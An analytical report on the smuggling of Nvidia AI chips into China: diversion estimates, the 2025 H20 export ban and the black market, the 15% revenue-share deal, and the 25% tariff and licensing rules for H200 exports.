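| 1,000 B200 servers are in both entries | 146,000 | 583,000 |
| All of Megaspeed's missing chips are in both entries | 109,000 | 434,000 |
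| No overlap, and all of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 197,000 | 790,000 |

Complete overlap would reduce the diversion estimate by 29%. The combined figure would fall less, from 660,000 to perhaps 550,000, because the count of dealers does not depend on these cases. That is still well inside the original interval.

The last row matters because the indictment is also new evidence that Megaspeed's chips went to China. Because that allegation rested on press reports in April, Epoch AI gave it much less weight than the one against Super Micro. A higher probability of diversion would raise the total, while an overlap would lower it. Some overlap now seems likely, but there is not enough evidence to say the April estimate was too high.

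### Trade records and the missing figures for 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* added a check that compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records, so it does not rely on a guessed detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because an exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide the destination and the Chinese importer has much less reason to hide the goods.

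Three billion dollars would buy about 170,000 H100e at the prices in the Super Micro entry (about $17,700 per H100e), or 130,000 at the black-market price of about $23,000. Either amount is close to the total for all known cases after discounts. If the gap consists mainly of AI servers, an 80% detection rate is hard to believe, because one route would account for most of the smuggling into China.

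But trade records often differ for reasons other than smuggling. China may record a server as Malaysian because a factory in Malaysia assembled it, while Malaysia records the same machine as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips. Adding the Malaysian figure to the database's total could also count some chips twice, because several of the known cases involved shipments through Malaysia.

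Neither the trade data nor any of the three estimates covers 2026. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by the end of November 2026. This extrapolation is unreliable because arrests disrupted several networks during the year and the US government began to license H200 exports. C4ADS' search of Chinese government records extends into January 2026, but it found only chips that public bodies had named in documents. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

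### Nvidia's denials

There was already considerable evidence of chip diversion when Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was none. Singapore had charged three people in a server fraud case involving $390 million of transactions, and BIS had stopped Hsu's shipment in Atlanta. CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Tom's Hardware responded to Nvidia's claim by pointing to the healthy black market for Nvidia chips in China.

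This evidence established that smuggling happened, but it was much weaker on how many chips were smuggled. Anyone can advertise chips they do not have, and several dealers can list the same stock. Nvidia could reasonably have challenged an estimate of 140,000 chips on those grounds, but they did not justify denying diversion altogether. Huang had dropped that denial by December 2026.

Nvidia could help narrow the range. Its count of the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites is already one of the two figures used to calculate the database's second-largest entry. If its staff recorded serial numbers, investigators could work out which of Megaspeed's imported GPUs were missing and look for them in Super Micro's sales records. Any match would be a chip the database had counted twice.

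## The three-month ban on H20 sales in 2025

From April to July 2025, Chinese companies could not legally buy the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for them. The Financial Times found that dealers in China sold at least $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips during those months. The timing suggests that the ban pushed buyers to the black market, but smuggling was well established before the ban, and the much stronger B200 was also reaching the black market that spring.

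### The licence requirement and its cost to Nvidia

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered either feature. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government granted no licences until August, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

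Nvidia had few other customers for the H20. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy, less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one, for a total of about $10.5 billion by late July. Demand elsewhere was so strong that Nvidia still forecast slightly higher total revenue for the next quarter.

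Many Chinese buyers had prepared for the ban by stockpiling H20s. Reports of tighter limits were circulating by early March, and purchases surged in response, according to CTech's *China's AI chip gray market threatens US export restrictions*. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in roughly the ten weeks before the ban took effect, about a quarter of everything China spent on the chip between its launch and the ban. Companies with large stockpiles had no urgent need for smuggled chips in May.

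Losing access to the H20 for longer would have been serious for Chinese companies. Biden administration officials had considered restricting the chip and decided against it. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported an estimate from those officials that Chinese companies would pay three to six times as much to run advanced models without the H20.

### The Financial Times investigation

The newspaper published its findings on 24 July. Its reporters had examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. They found distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces selling B200s, H100s and H200s. Singh (2025) recounts in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* that several of these distributors began supplying B200s in May to companies that equip data centres for Chinese AI groups. Reuters, Singh's employer,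 could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

Some dealers advertised on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese social media apps, and let customers test the machines before collecting them. One dealer compared the trade to a seafood market with "no shortage", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Pictures of the goods showed the logos of Super Micro, Dell and Asus. The Financial Times did not suggest that these companies knew about the sales, and it found no evidence that Nvidia did.

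Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) makes clear that the $1 billion is an estimate based on the contracts. It could be too high if some deals fell through or the same goods appeared in two dealers' contracts. It is more likely too low, because the reporters can hardly have seen every contract in a secretive trade. The sum includes older chips as well as B200s, although some later accounts describe all of it as B200s.

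Gate of the Era, a reseller in Anhui, accounted for almost 40% of the total. It obtained at least two bulk consignments of B200s and sold nearly $400 million worth of hardware, partly through other dealers, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The hardware came in units that the press called racks, though most of the trade calls them servers. Each was about the size of a large suitcase and held eight B200s, along with the parts and software needed to connect it to a data centre.

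Each server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000. At those prices, Gate of the Era's sales would come to roughly 800 to 950 servers, containing 6,500 to 7,600 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* puts the price about 50% above the American one, which left more than $100,000 per server for the people who moved it. That markup would make up about a third of Gate of the Era's sales, or $130 million, which the company probably had to share with its suppliers and middlemen abroad.

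### The return of the H20 and Beijing's response

In July NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese deliveries of rare-earth magnets, although the administration had earlier ruled out such a trade and Beijing indicated that there was no deal. Officials also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, so that Huawei would not get their money and experience. Others in the administration replied that H20 sales would strengthen China's technology companies.

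Soon after the news, resellers reported a dip in B200 sales while their customers considered the H20, according to Notebookcheck. Tom's Hardware also describes the market as having "quieted down". Neither gives a figure for the fall. In *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, Lee and Li describe demand for the B200, H100 and H200 as still robust.

The dip is the best evidence that some customers regarded the H20 and the B200 as alternatives, because it came days after the announcement and nothing suggests that B200s had become harder to get. But no H20s had arrived yet, and customers may have been waiting for lower prices or for the newer B300, which some dealers were already advertising.

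Anyone waiting for the H20 would have waited a long time. The US government began reviewing licence applications in late July and granted the first licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, and a month later it had still shipped none under the new licences, according to Quartz.

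Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging them from buying H20s. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, but it did not impose a general ban. In some notices, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of domestic chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware.

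Advisor Perspectives gives two reasons for the pressure. Chinese officials feared that the chips could report their location or be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. American proposals to track exported chips are unlikely to have eased this fear. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and had been urging them to do so since at least September 2024, well before the American ban. Lennart Heim suggested that the authorities were using uncertainty to ensure Huawei could sell all the chips it could make, while still letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs.

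Few Chinese companies bought H20s after the ban, even if Beijing intended to let them. In August Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if political problems were resolved, but sales came to about $50 million. TrendForce reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the absence of large orders. Sales under the licences totalled about $60 million by February 2026, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, compared with $4.6 billion in the weeks before the ban.

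The summer of 2025 is less useful as an experiment because the H20s still did not arrive after Washington lifted its ban. The case that the ban caused smuggling would be much stronger if smuggling had risen during the ban and fallen when legal sales returned. If the shortage of H20s had been driving black-market sales, those sales should have recovered once buyers realised the chips were not coming. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether they did.

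### Whether the ban caused the surge

Dealers told the Financial Times that demand for the B200 had soared after the ban. They were well placed to see the rise, but they could not easily tell customers who had lost access to the H20 from those who wanted the newest chip. The B200 is so much better for training that many buyers would have wanted it even if H20 sales had continued.

The trade in Blackwell servers also began before the ban. The Wall Street Journal reported on it in early March, according to WorldECR's *WSJ* (2025). According to CTech's summary, James Luo, a trader in Shenzhen, took an order in January for a dozen Blackwell servers from a customer in Shanghai, who put about $3 million into escrow. Some dealers offered hundreds of servers within a month, most of them probably H200s. Gate of the Era's summer sales work out to around 300 a month, so if those dealers were telling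 the truth, the black market already had sellers that large. Gate of the Era was founded in February, two months before the ban.

Prices moved in the opposite direction from what a surge in demand alone would produce.

| Date | Black-market price of a server with eight Blackwell GPUs | Premium over the normal price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, before the ban | Over $600,000 | Nearly 100% |
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | About 85% |
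| July 2025 | 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | About 50% |

The May premium is calculated from July's normal price, which may not have been the same in May. The earliest quotes are for a product that had barely started shipping, and all the prices come from a handful of traders. Still, prices fell while sales were apparently growing, so supply must have grown faster than demand. If the ban had sent thousands of new customers to dealers with a fixed stock, prices should have risen. The ban may have increased demand as well, but the size of the increase can't be determined from prices alone.

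The extra supply may have come partly from the servers in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. With a 50% markup, they would have sold there for about $765 million, or three-quarters of the Financial Times' total. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products, particularly in connection with Gate of the Era, but that nobody has established how many servers appear in both accounts. If many do, the AI Diffusion Rule's approaching deadline, rather than the H20 ban, may explain the timing of much of the summer's trade.

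The size of the surge is uncertain because nobody had made a similar count for an earlier quarter. The $1 billion worth of chips that the Financial Times found comes to about 44,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's estimate for the last three months of 2024, which includes undetected smuggling, is about 52,000. If the Financial Times found most of the trade, there was no surge, but if it found only a quarter, smuggling had more than tripled. Epoch AI's higher estimate for 2025 does not resolve this uncertainty because its model assumes that the biggest dealers could sell more during the ban.

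The two chips also had different customers. Large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent wanted the H20. Smuggled B200s went mainly to independent data-centre operators, smaller firms and organisations already on American blacklists, because a big company with business abroad would risk its standing with foreign regulators by installing them. The ban could still have affected the black market indirectly. A technology company that could not buy H20s might have rented more capacity from a Chinese data centre without asking where the operator got its chips.

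A single episode is not enough to separate these causes cleanly. The ideal comparison would be a country where smuggled B200s arrived at the same time but H20 sales continued, and no such country exists. Prices for smuggled H200s would be a partial substitute, since that chip was already widely available before the ban. If the same dealers had charged a higher premium for it in June than in March, new demand would be a likely explanation. CTech put the March price of an eight-chip H200 server at about $250,000, only modestly above the normal price, but there is no reliable price series to compare it with.

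The episode is better evidence of how far smuggling can replace a lost legal supply. At earlier prices, the $10.5 billion in lost H20 sales would have bought about 860,000 chips with a combined processing capacity of 128,000 H100e. The smuggled chips that the Financial Times found had about a third of that capacity and about 4% of the H20s' combined memory bandwidth. Even if the ban caused all of this smuggling, it kept far more computing power out of China than the smugglers brought in.

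## The 15% revenue share on H20 sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. In return they would receive export licences for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, a similar chip for the Chinese market. The government never published a rule requiring the payment. Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under the licences, so its 15% would have come to about $9 million.

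### The agreement

Jensen Huang met President Trump on 6 August, and the Commerce Department reportedly began issuing H20 licences two days later. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported the terms on 10 August, citing an anonymous source. Trump confirmed Nvidia's part the next day. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down to 15%, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

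Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". Ruwitch (2025) notes in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* that it was unclear what legal authority the president was using. Nvidia said only that it followed the government's rules.

The payment was probably not the reason Washington lifted the H20 ban. The administration had assured Nvidia of licences in July, before anyone reported a charge. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, described the 15% as an add-on to a decision that came out of trade talks with China (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). But Nvidia received no licences until August, so the government could still have used them as leverage to get the money.

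### The missing regulation and the small sales

On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had not put it into a regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. There was still no regulation in May 2026, when Nvidia wrote in a quarterly filing that officials expected "15% or more" of the revenue from its licensed sales. By then the government was also licensing the H200, so "or more" may reflect the 25% charge on that chip.

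Without a regulation, it was unclear how the charge would work. A regulation would normally settle which price the 15% applies to, when the money is due and which office collects it. The choice of price matters because, for a chip sold inside a server, 15% of Nvidia's price is much less than 15% of what the Chinese customer pays.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports the $60 million in sales, which would be roughly 4,900 chips at the average price before the ban. But AIwire's *Trump Ties AI Chip Exports to Revenue Sharing* put Nvidia's stock at 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, with another 300,000 on order from TSMC. By August 2026, Nvidia was assuming in its financial forecasts that it would sell no data-centre computing products in China.

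AMD sold more. It had some licences by the autumn of 2025 but recorded no MI308 revenue from Chinese customers in the quarter to 27 September. In the following quarter it took in about $390 million from the chip in China. According to Sun (2026), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said customers had placed these orders earlier in 2025 and AMD had been waiting for a licence to fill them. AMD expected about $100 million more in early 2026 and forecast nothing after that.

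| Sales in China | Revenue | 15% share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, under the August 2025 licences | about $60 million | $9 million |
| AMD MI308, last quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | $59 million |
| AMD MI308, first quarter of 2026 (forecast) | about $100 million | $15 million |
| Nvidia H20, what Nvidia had hoped to sell in one quarter | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |

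The last column shows calculated amounts, not recorded payments. Su said AMD was prepared to pay the 15%, according to Particle.news' *AMD Wins Licenses to Ship MI308 AI Chips to China*, but this does not establish that it paid. In its May 2026 account of the licences, Nvidia mentions the government's expectation but no payment, so it is unclear whether the government received any money from either company.

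### The constitutional and statutory objections

The Export Clause in Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that 15% of sales revenue was plainly a tax, whatever the administration called it, and that he did not expect the arrangement to last.

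The administration could answer that the charge depends on revenue, not on the number of chips exported. In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubts that courts would accept this argument, given earlier cases.

The government could also call the payment a fee. The Supreme Court allows it to charge exporters for services they use, as long as the charge matches the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the court struck down a 0.125% harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on how much the exporter used the port. The 15% share has the same weakness, because a licence for 10,000 chips takes little more work to review than one for 1,000 but would bring in ten times as much money.

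Calling the payment a fee also creates a problem under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's rules. The act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. AIwire suggests that the act might allow a regulatory fee that supports oversight, but that is hard to reconcile with the ban.

A narrower reading of the act would help the administration more. The 15% applies to sales, so a company that gets a licence and sells nothing owes nothing, and the government could argue that the share is not a charge for considering the application. But Trump said he wanted the money because he was giving Nvidia a release, so a court could reasonably conclude that Nvidia was paying for the licence.

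### Taiwanese manufacture, consent and the right to sue

Reinsch points out that many of the chips go to customers directly from Taiwan, not from an American state, so the Export Clause may not protect them. This is the administration's best reply on the constitutional point. The ban on licence fees would still apply, because it covers goods wherever they are. The president would also need a law allowing him to collect the money, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

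The companies' consent is a weaker defence. A company can give the government money, and a truly voluntary payment is not a tax, but Nvidia needed licences that the government controlled. If consent under those conditions were enough, an agency could avoid almost any limit on its power to charge by refusing permission until the applicant agreed to pay.

The administration's strongest protection was the lack of a likely plaintiff. To sue in federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would clearly have it if they paid, but they had agreed to the arrangement and needed further licences from the same government. Nvidia would have been suing over about $9 million, in a year when its revenue was $216 billion. A Chinese customer could claim that the charge had raised its price, but would have to prove that Nvidia had passed on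 the cost. Members of Congress and ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue merely because they think a policy is illegal.

The lack of a regulation made a lawsuit even harder, because challengers usually ask a court to set aside a published rule or a formal decision. Nvidia still warned in its August filing, quoted in Capital Brief (2025), that a request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

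### Who pays a 15% charge

Suppose Nvidia sells an H20 for $12,000. It pays the government $1,800 and keeps $10,200. To keep the full $12,000, it has to raise the price to $12,000 ÷ 0.85, or about $14,118, which is 17.6% more. The increase has to be more than $1,800 because the government also takes 15% of the increase.

| | Buyer pays | Government receives | Nvidia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
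| Nvidia absorbs the charge | $12,000 | $1,800 | $10,200 |
| They share it | $13,000 | $1,950 | $11,050 |
| Buyer bears the charge | $14,118 | $2,118 | $12,000 |

Nvidia had good reason to absorb most of the charge because it had already paid to make several hundred thousand unsold H20s. Once the cost of making a product is spent, the seller earns most by choosing the price that brings in the most revenue. That price is the same whether the seller keeps all of the revenue or 85% of it, so a charge on revenue gives the seller no reason to raise the price. Receiving $10,200 for an unsold chip was also much better than receiving nothing, which helps explain why Nvidia agreed.

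The charge gives Nvidia only a small incentive to raise its price for new chips. If an H20 costs $3,000 to make, which would match Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%, absorbing the charge would cut the gross profit on each chip from $9,000 to $7,200, or by 20%. The charge would affect Nvidia's choice of price in the same way as an increase in the production cost from $3,000 to about $3,529. In a simple model in which demand falls steadily as the price rises, a seller without close competitors passes on half of such an increase, so the buyer would pay about $265 more, or roughly 2%.

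Competition from Huawei, which would not owe the 15% share, would make it harder for Nvidia to raise prices. Nvidia also says in its annual report that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs. The share would therefore have come mostly out of Nvidia's profits and done little to discourage Chinese buyers or push them towards smugglers.

### Gertz's dilemma

Geoff Gertz, a researcher at CNAS, objected that the government should not allow H20 sales to China at any price if they endangered national security, and had no reason to charge Nvidia for them if they did not. Supporters of the sales often stressed that the H20 was under the 2023 performance limits and therefore not a threat, but that does not explain why Nvidia should pay.

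The dilemma is avoidable if the risk is a matter of degree. Governments tax petrol and tobacco without banning them because each sale does some harm, but the product is worth more to many buyers than the harm it does. A chip that slightly increases China's military or technological strength could be similar. The tax would then have to reflect the harm, so that only sales worth more than the harm went ahead.

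The 15% rate had no such basis. Trump and Huang reached it by haggling, and it applied equally to two different chips. If Nvidia absorbed the charge, Chinese demand would barely change, so the charge would prevent very few harmful sales. The harm from a chip also depends little on its price. An H20 that helps run a military system does the same damage whether the buyer paid $12,000 or $14,000.

Trump himself gave a different justification, that the government was granting something valuable and should be paid for it, much as it auctions radio frequencies to telephone companies. That could justify a charge even if the H20 is harmless. But radio frequencies are scarce because two companies cannot use the same one in the same place without interference, whereas the government itself makes export licences scarce. An administration that can sell exceptions to its own restrictions has a reason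 to keep restrictions that serve no purpose and to approve exports it should refuse.

### Security, revenue and dependence on American technology

Critics in both parties worried about that second danger. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the deal would signal that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, warned against giving the government an incentive to license sales that would improve China's AI. Scissors compared giving up security for tax revenue to cutting the defence budget. Reinsch thought the damage would go beyond China policy, because companies would learn they could buy the regulation they wanted.

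Even if Nvidia had sold $5 billion worth of H20s every quarter, the government would have received only $3 billion a year, less than 0.4% of a defence budget of more than $800 billion. A government weighing the risks carefully would not accept a serious loss of security for that amount. But political leaders may value a visible payment for reasons other than its size. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the deal suggested export decisions now depended on "political whim".

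Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales, saying the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers became "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rework some of it to use Huawei's, so the more they write, the harder it is to switch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington did not want Chinese technology to become the standard in other countries.

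This argument for selling the H20 also counts against taxing it. If Washington wants Chinese companies to choose Nvidia over Huawei, a charge that only Nvidia pays works against that aim, because it would either make the H20 more expensive or leave Nvidia with less money for research. The dependence argument also assumes that Beijing will let companies become dependent. Reinsch thought China was determined to develop its own chips whether or not the United States sold it more, and the Chinese pressure against the H20 that summer supports his view.

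### Other rates and uses for the money

Trump's opening request for 20% would have brought in $12 million on the H20s that Nvidia sold, $3 million more than the agreed rate. He also mentioned 30% to 50% when discussing a possible version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for China. Ruwitch took this as the share of revenue Trump wanted, while AIwire took it as the required reduction in the chip's performance. AIwire's reading is more likely because Trump was describing a weakened chip, so the remark is poor evidence that he planned a higher tax.

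Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and proposed extending it to other products. Several analysts who spoke to Gordon expected it to remain a one-off, and the historian Chris Miller thought the backlash would discourage any further weakening of the controls. Four months later, however, Trump announced the 25% charge on H200 sales.

Spending the proceeds on enforcement would have given the charge a clearer purpose. The 15% share of AMD's sales in a single quarter could have doubled BIS's enforcement budget of about $55 million a year. If Nvidia had sold all the H20s it had in stock and the 300,000 on order at $12,000 each, the government's share would have been $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, about thirty times that budget. But money the government collects normally goes to the Treasury, and BIS can spend it only if Congress approves it.

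A charge meant to pay for enforcement could also be much lower. Raising an extra $55 million from the same 900,000 to one million chips would take about $60 a chip, or half a percent of the price. Under the *United States Shoe* decision, a fixed amount tied to the cost of inspections would be easier to defend as a fee than a percentage of revenue would. Congress would probably still have to amend the Export Control Reform Act to allow it.

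## The 25% tariff on H200 chips bound for China

The government never put the 15% charge on H20 sales into a regulation, but it published two measures for the stronger H200, both effective on 15 January 2026. A BIS rule made licensed exports of the chip to China possible, and Proclamation 11002 imposed a 25% duty on it when it enters the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would normally have no reason to pass through the United States. They now have to, because the BIS rule requires an American laboratory to test them before export. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between late July and late October 2026, then stopped shipping them.

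### The conditions for a licence

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits and the B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The agency quoted him in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

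The Bureau of Industry and Security also set a volume cap. An exporter has to show that total exports of a chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The rule measures both amounts in TPP, but for a single model this is equivalent to counting chips. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipments to the date of the application, so a chip that has sold well in the United States for years starts with a large allowance.

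The cap keeps China's legal supply of each model below the American supply, but it does not limit China's total. AMD's MI325X has a separate allowance, and every further American sale raises the limit. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China had about 1.8 million H100e of computing capacity on its territory at the end of 2025, so even 500,000 H200s would increase it by more than a quarter.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is easy to certify for chips already in a warehouse but harder for new ones, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related processes.

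The conditions also bar military users from receiving the chips, and require the Chinese company that receives them to screen its own customers so that military users cannot rent them remotely. If the company rents out computing time, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The company must also agree not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. BIS plans to check these statements routinely, but its officers would need Chinese cooperation to visit a data centre in China.

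The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, and it can do this by testing a sample from each shipment. The test would catch a B200 sold as an H200 but would not reveal who will use the chips. A laboratory in Taiwan could make the same measurements, but BIS would find it harder to supervise.

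The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, even if BIS would approve an identical chip shipped from California.

### Which chips owe the duty

Proclamation 11002 is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites American dependence on foreign factories. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs.

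The duty covers very few products. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and to chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names both as examples.

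| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits for case-by-case review | Within the tariff's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | about 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 | No | No |

The ranges closely follow particular products. The H100, for example, meets the performance limits for a licence, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. If Nvidia still had H100s to sell, it could in principle send them to China through an American laboratory without paying the 25%.

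The tariff exempts most chips imported for use in the United States. The exemptions cover chips used there for data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. That leaves mainly chips on their way to another country, and White & Case concludes that the tariff is unlikely to apply to anything else.

### One chip's route from Taiwan to China

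Suppose a Chinese company agrees to buy an H200 for $30,000. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence, giving the buyer's name, the chip's specifications and the number of H200s it has sold in the United States. Once the chip is ready, it flies from Taiwan to an American airport.

When the chip enters the United States, the importer has to declare whether it falls within the ranges the tariff covers and whether an exemption applies. This chip is going to China, so the importer owes a duty of 25% of its customs value, which is $7,500 if customs officers accept the $30,000 sale price as that value. The laboratory then tests a sample from the shipment, the exporter sends the certificate to BIS, and the chip leaves for China.

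The United States normally refunds up to 99% of the duty on many goods that leave the country again unused, a refund called *drawback*. On a $7,500 duty, the refund could be as much as $7,425, leaving the Treasury $75. But Clause 6 of the proclamation rules out drawback, a restriction that National Law Review also points out to companies planning to re-export chips to China.

Companies can often avoid duty on goods in transit by keeping them in a *foreign-trade zone*, an area inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for most duties. The BIS rule makes this difficult because the laboratory must test the chips in "the customs territory of the United States", which does not include the zones. To save duty, an exporter might try to leave most of a shipment in a zone and bring in only the laboratory's samples, but this would put the licence at risk because BIS decides each application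 at its discretion.

A third possibility is temporary admission under bond, which exempts some goods that enter only for testing. The proclamation keeps in force the chapter of the tariff schedule that contains this exemption, but the exemption generally excludes goods imported for sale. Nvidia does not seem to expect to use it, since it told investors that any H200 shipped under the programme would be subject to the 25% tariff.

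The duty applies to products containing a covered chip, so a seller importing a complete server would also pay 25% on its case, ordinary processors and networking parts. The seller would save money by importing bare boards for testing and having the server built in China.

### How the government set the rate

Trump announced the 25% rate on 8 December 2025, when he said he would allow the sales. The Commerce Secretary did not send him the report on semiconductor imports until 22 December. The report, from an investigation that began in April, recommended a 25% tariff on a very narrow group of chips. The proclamation gives no calculation showing why 25% would protect national security better than 10% or 50%, and the Commerce Department had not published the report when the tariff began.

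The 25% tariff can't be compared directly with the 15% charge on the H20, because the tariff is a share of the chip's value at customs, while the H20 charge was a share of Nvidia's revenue. American law normally bases customs value on the price paid when the goods were sold for export to the United States. If Nvidia imports the finished chips itself, that price could be what it paid its manufacturers, which is much less than what the Chinese customer pays.

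| Customs value of a chip sold for $30,000 | Duty | Share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, the full sale price | $7,500 | 25% |
| $18,000 | $4,500 | 15% |
| $7,500, near production cost at a 75% gross margin | $1,875 | 6.25% |

The 25% duty costs less than the 15% revenue share would if the customs value is below 60% of the sale price. Trump had described the charge as a 25% fee on the sales, so a low customs value would give the government much less than he promised. The proclamation does not settle what the customs value would be, and the margin on the H200 may differ from the 75% Nvidia earns across all its products.

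### Whether it is an export tax

One of the main objections to the H20 deal was that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Johannes Fritz, who runs the foundation behind the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, argues in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (2026) that the new arrangement has almost the same economic effect in a different legal form.

Fritz notes that no American factory makes the H200 or the MI325X, so the tariff doesn't protect domestic producers as an ordinary one would. The exemptions also support his case, because they make the duty depend on where a chip is going next. If two identical H200s arrived on the same plane, one for a data centre in Texas and the other for a company in Shanghai, the importer would owe nothing on the first and thousands of dollars on the second.

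Fritz treats the export licence, the American testing requirement and the tariff as one mechanism. If BIS allowed testing in Taiwan, the chips would never become American imports. Without the tariff, the detour through the United States would cost only freight and laboratory fees. He leaves open whether officials planned the combination. White & Case thinks the tariff carries out Trump's December announcement, which makes it likely that they did.

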